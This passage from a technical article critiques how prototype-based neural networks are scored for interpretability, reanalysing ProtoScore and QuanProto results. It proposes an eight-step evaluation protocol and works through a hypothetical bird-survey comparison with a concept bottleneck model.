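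They also treat several properties as met by design. In their view, a part-prototype model's reasoning is correct because the explanation and the model are the same thing, and only the pictures need testing. This argument from design covers only the stages after the backbone. Marking a property as met by design also removes it from the comparison, so if the assumption is wrong for one of the models, the scores won't show it.

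### ProtoScore and its total

ProtoScore, the framework by Monke and colleagues that supplied the continuity and consistency formulas above, scores seven of the twelve properties. It leaves out context and coherence because they need human judges. It also leaves out three others, treating completeness as met by design, composition as identical for all prototype methods, and controllability as not applicable because most prototype models are static. Controllability may still apply to some models, since people have removed coloured-square prototypes from a ProtoPNet. Monke and colleagues add two properties, input completeness and cohesion of the latent (embedding) space.

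| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs that get the same predicted class as their prototype, once the decoder has turned the prototype into an input |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Silhouette score of the prototypes |
| Compactness | exp(−0.08 × (M − 1)) for M prototypes |
| Confidence | exp(−average distance from an input to its nearest prototype) |
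| Input completeness | Share of clusters in the data that have a representative prototype |
| Cohesion | Silhouette score of the clusters |

A point's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. A prototype counts as representative of a cluster if it is closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's members are on average.

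The total is the plain average of the nine scores. Monke and colleagues used it to compare two methods, MAP and MSP, on ECG200, a set of 200 recorded heartbeats, 67 of them abnormal. They trained five versions of each method, all with four prototypes. The fourth version of each scored as follows:

| Score | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Continuity | 1.00 | 0.86 |
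| Contrastivity | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Covariate complexity | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Compactness | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Input completeness | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Cohesion | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| **Average of all nine** | **0.66** | **0.64** |
| **Average without input completeness** | **0.67** | **0.70** |

The last row is recalculated from the published scores and doesn't appear in the ProtoScore paper. MSP is ahead on five of the nine scores and MAP on three, but MAP wins the total because of its large lead on input completeness. Giving that score slightly less than half the weight of the others would make the two models tie.

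The pattern in the fourth versions also holds on average across all five. MAP leads by 0.66 to 0.59, but both methods score 0.66 when input completeness is left out. MAP's whole advantage on this dataset therefore comes from the input completeness score.

That score also favours MAP's way of making prototypes. ProtoScore finds its reference clusters by running k-means on the embeddings, as MAP does for its prototypes, though separately for each class. KMEx had a similar advantage on the count of unused prototypes. MAP's five values (0.67, 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.57) are what we would get if all four prototypes represented a cluster every time and only the number of clusters varied, between five and seven. If so, the variation reflects how ProtoScore divided the data and is little evidence about the prototypes.

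Dropping the score isn't clearly right either. Four of the five MSP versions have an input completeness of exactly zero, so none of their prototypes is near the centre of any cluster. That is a serious defect for a doctor who wants to see typical heartbeats, but it may not matter to an engineer who wants to know which reference points the classifier uses.

A model can score perfectly on correctness without learning to classify. If it puts every heartbeat in one class, it always agrees with its prototypes, so it can't fail this test. The first MSP version scores 1.00 on correctness, but its classification loss is 0.64, which is what you'd get by giving every heartbeat the same 33.5% chance of being abnormal. Its total score is 0.59, while the fifth version, with a classification loss of 0.12, has a total of 0.61. The total therefore barely separates a model that has learned almost nothing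 from one that classifies well.

The assumption about completeness looks wrong for MAP. Monke and colleagues say MAP can explain existing models without modifying them, and in their experiments its classifier is a separately trained network. The classifier's predictions therefore don't have to pass through the prototypes, which makes MAP a post-hoc method. MSP's predictions depend on its prototypes. This is probably the most important difference between the two for someone who wants a self-explainable model, but it doesn't affect any of the nine scores.

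### QuanProto: 22 scores and no total

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) presents QuanProto, a library of 22 metrics for five of the Co-12 properties: completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. Thirteen of the metrics are new to prototype models. The library reports each metric separately.

The comparison covered ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. Two were the usual bird dataset and a dataset of 196 car models. The third, NICO, has ten kinds of animal, photographed against different backgrounds in the training and test images. In the fourth, AWA2, the models predict 49 visible attributes of an animal instead of a single class, so accuracy isn't comparable with that on the other datasets. All three models had the same backbone, the same 7-by-7 feature map and 50 tuning trials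 for each dataset. The results are averages over four runs.

The table shows accuracy, followed by the number of prototypes active in a typical image out of the number the model started with. A prototype counts as active if its similarity score is more than a tenth of the highest score.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2%; 1,348 of 2,000 | 67.3%; 168 of 205 | 74.0%; 68 of 2,048 |
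| Cars | 82.6%; 1,198 of 1,960 | 83.3%; 170 of 201 | 85.8%; 69 of 2,048 |
| NICO | 90.0%; 16 of 50 | 89.9%; 3 of 50 | 91.4%; 71 of 2,048 |
| AWA2 | 43.9%; 184 of 490 | 46.3%; 88 of 168 | 62.4%; 70 of 2,048 |

PIP-Net is the most accurate on every dataset. It was also the most robust when Schlinge and colleagues changed the lighting, added noise and compressed the images. We would expect this, because its training rewards giving two altered views of an image the same prototypes. They conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three models.

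On NICO, however, PIP-Net has the most active prototypes instead of the fewest. The other two models started with only 50 prototypes there, so the set-up prevented them from reaching PIP-Net's 71. Dividing the number of active prototypes by the starting number puts PIP-Net first on all four datasets, with 3% to 4% active, but this favours models that start with hundreds of prototypes they don't need.

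Other ways of counting prototypes change which model ranks first. On birds, ProtoPool has the smallest gallery, with 205 prototypes against the 858 that PIP-Net still uses after training. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net tie on prototypes per species, with roughly 14 each, calculated from the published share of zero weights in the last layer (about 99.3% for both). They tie even though ProtoPNet has 20 times as many active prototypes, because most of those have no weight for the predicted species.

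The ranking also depends on what the evaluator considers a fault. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) reused the library to test a new model that processes separate cut-out regions of an image. On cropped bird photographs, 26% of the area that ProtoPNet highlights is background, compared with 62% for PIP-Net and 73% for ProtoPool. PIP-Net leads on most other measures, but an evaluator worried about models recognising birds by their background, such as water, would pick ProtoPNet.

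The two papers use opposite directions for object overlap, the share of the bird that a highlighted region covers. Schlinge and colleagues treat low values as better, because a prototype should stand for a part. Meinert and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, treat high values as better, because a prototype should focus on the object. Their model covers 43% of the bird and ProtoPool covers 4%, so each ranks best under one paper's scoring and worst under the other's. Both directions are defensible, but averaging this metric with others requires choosing one.

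Cropping also had a large effect. On photographs cropped to the bird, PIP-Net scored 48.3% and ProtoPNet 47.1% on how consistently a prototype lands on the same body part. On uncropped photographs, PIP-Net scored 45.6% and ProtoPNet 63.9%. Part of ProtoPNet's gain may come from its highlighted regions covering twice as much of the bird when the bird is smaller in the frame, which makes hitting the same part easier. This can't be the full explanation, because PIP-Net's coverage also doubled and its score fell.

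Testing all models under the same conditions can put some at a disadvantage. Schlinge and colleagues attribute most of PIP-Net's 8% drop below its original accuracy to the 7-by-7 map, which is coarser than its usual one. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool also fell 5% to 10% short of their published results on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to know whether the models' interpretable properties survive imperfect training. That is a reasonable question, but someone choosing a model would care more about how each one performs at its best.

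### A total or a profile?

There are practical reasons to combine the scores into a single total. A hospital can install only one model, and a reader who gets 22 separate scores will still weigh them against each other, probably without saying how. Monke and colleagues want a quick summary that helps practitioners choose which models to test in an expensive user study. Nauta and colleagues also hope that developers will train models to score well on explanation metrics, and training on several metrics usually means combining them into one objective.

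Gautam and colleagues say in their KMEx paper that they aimed to show the consequences of design choices, not to rank models. They point out that robust explanations of single predictions may matter more than diverse prototypes in some applications. Monke and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a high total score can hide poor correctness, which would be a serious problem in healthcare, and suggest that a later version could let users set the weights.

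Averaging all nine scores equally gives some qualities more weight than others. Covariate complexity, confidence, input completeness and cohesion all tend to favor prototypes in tight, well-separated clusters, so the average counts roughly the same quality up to four times and consistency only once.

A total score is unnecessary when one model is better on every score that matters. If the scores conflict, the result depends on how they are weighted, and the weights should suit the purpose of the comparison. The separate scores should therefore come first, and a total can follow if its author justifies the weights and states which other weights would change the result.

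### A protocol

The failures described so far suggest eight steps.

1. **State the purpose, then choose the scores.** An auditor looking for flaws wants to see background prototypes, while a student learning to identify birds doesn't. Evaluators should fix each score, and which direction counts as better, before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose the version of object overlap that suits their model.

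2. **Match the backbone, data, tuning effort and number of units.** Each of these can change a ranking by itself, as the 50 prototypes on NICO did. Where a shared setting handicaps one model, as the coarse grid did with PIP-Net, evaluators should test every model both in the shared setting and in the one its designers recommend.

3. **Include random and simple baselines.** Random patches, random units and random deletion orders show how much of a score comes for free. KMEx is a good simple baseline for prototypes because it needs no retraining. A complicated model that can't beat it has little to show for the extra training. For concept models, a nonsense vocabulary plays the same role.

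4. **Fix the scale of the embeddings.** Suppose someone halved every coordinate in the MSP model from the heartbeat table and adjusted the later layers so that no prediction changed. By ProtoScore's printed formulas, contrastivity would fall, but consistency, continuity and confidence would rise by more. Unless the published code normalises the distances, the total would go from 0.64 to 0.67 and overtake MAP's 0.66.

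5. **Train with several seeds and report intervals.** With four runs, a 95% interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the average. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's body-part consistency of 47.1% has an interval from 34% to 60%, which contains all of PIP-Net's (46% to 51%), so the order of the two is unknown. On uncropped photographs the intervals are 63% to 65% and 44% to 48%, and ProtoPNet's lead is clear. The same caution applies to pruning. Removing about 108 of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which Schlinge and colleagues read as a sign that background prototypes matter, but the standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.8 points.

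6. **Validate the metrics.** Each metric should first pass a test on a case with a known answer, such as a planted feature or a deleted prototype. It should also fail models that deserve to fail. Including one classifier that always predicts the same class would have exposed the problem with ProtoScore's correctness.

7. **Report separate scores before any total.** It also helps to set a minimum for the scores that the purpose depends on, so that a model with poor correctness can't make up for it by having few prototypes.

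8. **Add a human task wherever anyone claims the explanations are useful.** The task should have right and wrong answers. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who say that user studies are biased towards simple explanations that match people's expectations. This is a strong objection to asking people which explanation they like, and a weaker one to counting how many errors they catch. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* shows that researchers can run the same set of human experiments on many prototype models.

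Following these steps for two models in two settings with five seeds takes 20 training runs before any tuning. A team without the resources for this could drop metrics and keep the baselines and seeds, since five scores with known uncertainty are more informative than 22 without it.

### A prototype model against a concept model

Suppose the organisers of a bird survey are choosing between a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and a concept bottleneck model with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Volunteers will check each identification, and the explanations are meant to help them reject the wrong ones.

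The organisers train both models with the same backbone, photographs and tuning budget, using five seeds for each. Only the concept model uses attribute labels, so the organisers should report the labelling as extra work it requires. One model also has almost 18 times as many units as the other, but the organisers can match the length of explanations by allowing each species only five non-zero weights in the last layer of either model. Patches may still take longer to read than phrases, so the organisers should time the volunteers.

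| Score | Prototype model | Concept model | Can they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-zero weights per species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of deleting the displayed units, compared with random units | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the last layer |
| Intruder test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong identifications that volunteers reject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location change, unused prototypes | Yes | No | No |
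| Concept accuracy, leakage, effect of corrections | No | Yes | No |

In the deletion test, replacing each deleted score with its average over the training photographs treats the two models more equally than setting it to zero. A concept score of zero means that the attribute is absent, which is itself evidence, while a similarity score near zero means only that nothing matched.

The intruder test comes from Nauta and Seifert's recommendations for part-prototypes, but it also suits concepts. An evaluator shows people several photographs that score high on a unit and another photograph that doesn't, and asks them to find the odd one out. To keep the test fair, people should see whole photographs for both models and shouldn't see the concept's name. If they can't find the intruder, the unit probably doesn't stand for anything they would recognise.

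The scores in the last two rows have no common scale. Nobody can say whether a location change of 24% is worse than a leakage score of 0.05, and turning both into percentages wouldn't help. The organisers can still use the scores to check each model separately. If the "red wing" score leaks the species, they shouldn't show it to volunteers as a reason, however well the model does on other measures. Forcing a comparison by translating every explanation into body parts would discard the colour, which is the concept model's main advantage over an unlabelled patch. A box on the wing and the phrase "red wing" would both become "wing".

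For the human task, the organisers pick photographs for which both models predict the same species, so every volunteer judges the same identifications. One group sees only the species name and a confidence score. A second group also sees prototypes, and a third sees concepts instead of prototypes. Suppose the results per 100 identifications are as follows.

| Group | Wrong identifications rejected (of 20) | Correct identifications rejected (of 80) |
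|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 8 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 9 |
| Concepts | 12 | 15 |

The prototypes don't help. The concepts help volunteers catch two more errors but also lead them to throw away seven more correct records. If a false record does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a lost correct one, the survey should show volunteers the concepts. Otherwise, it should show no explanation.
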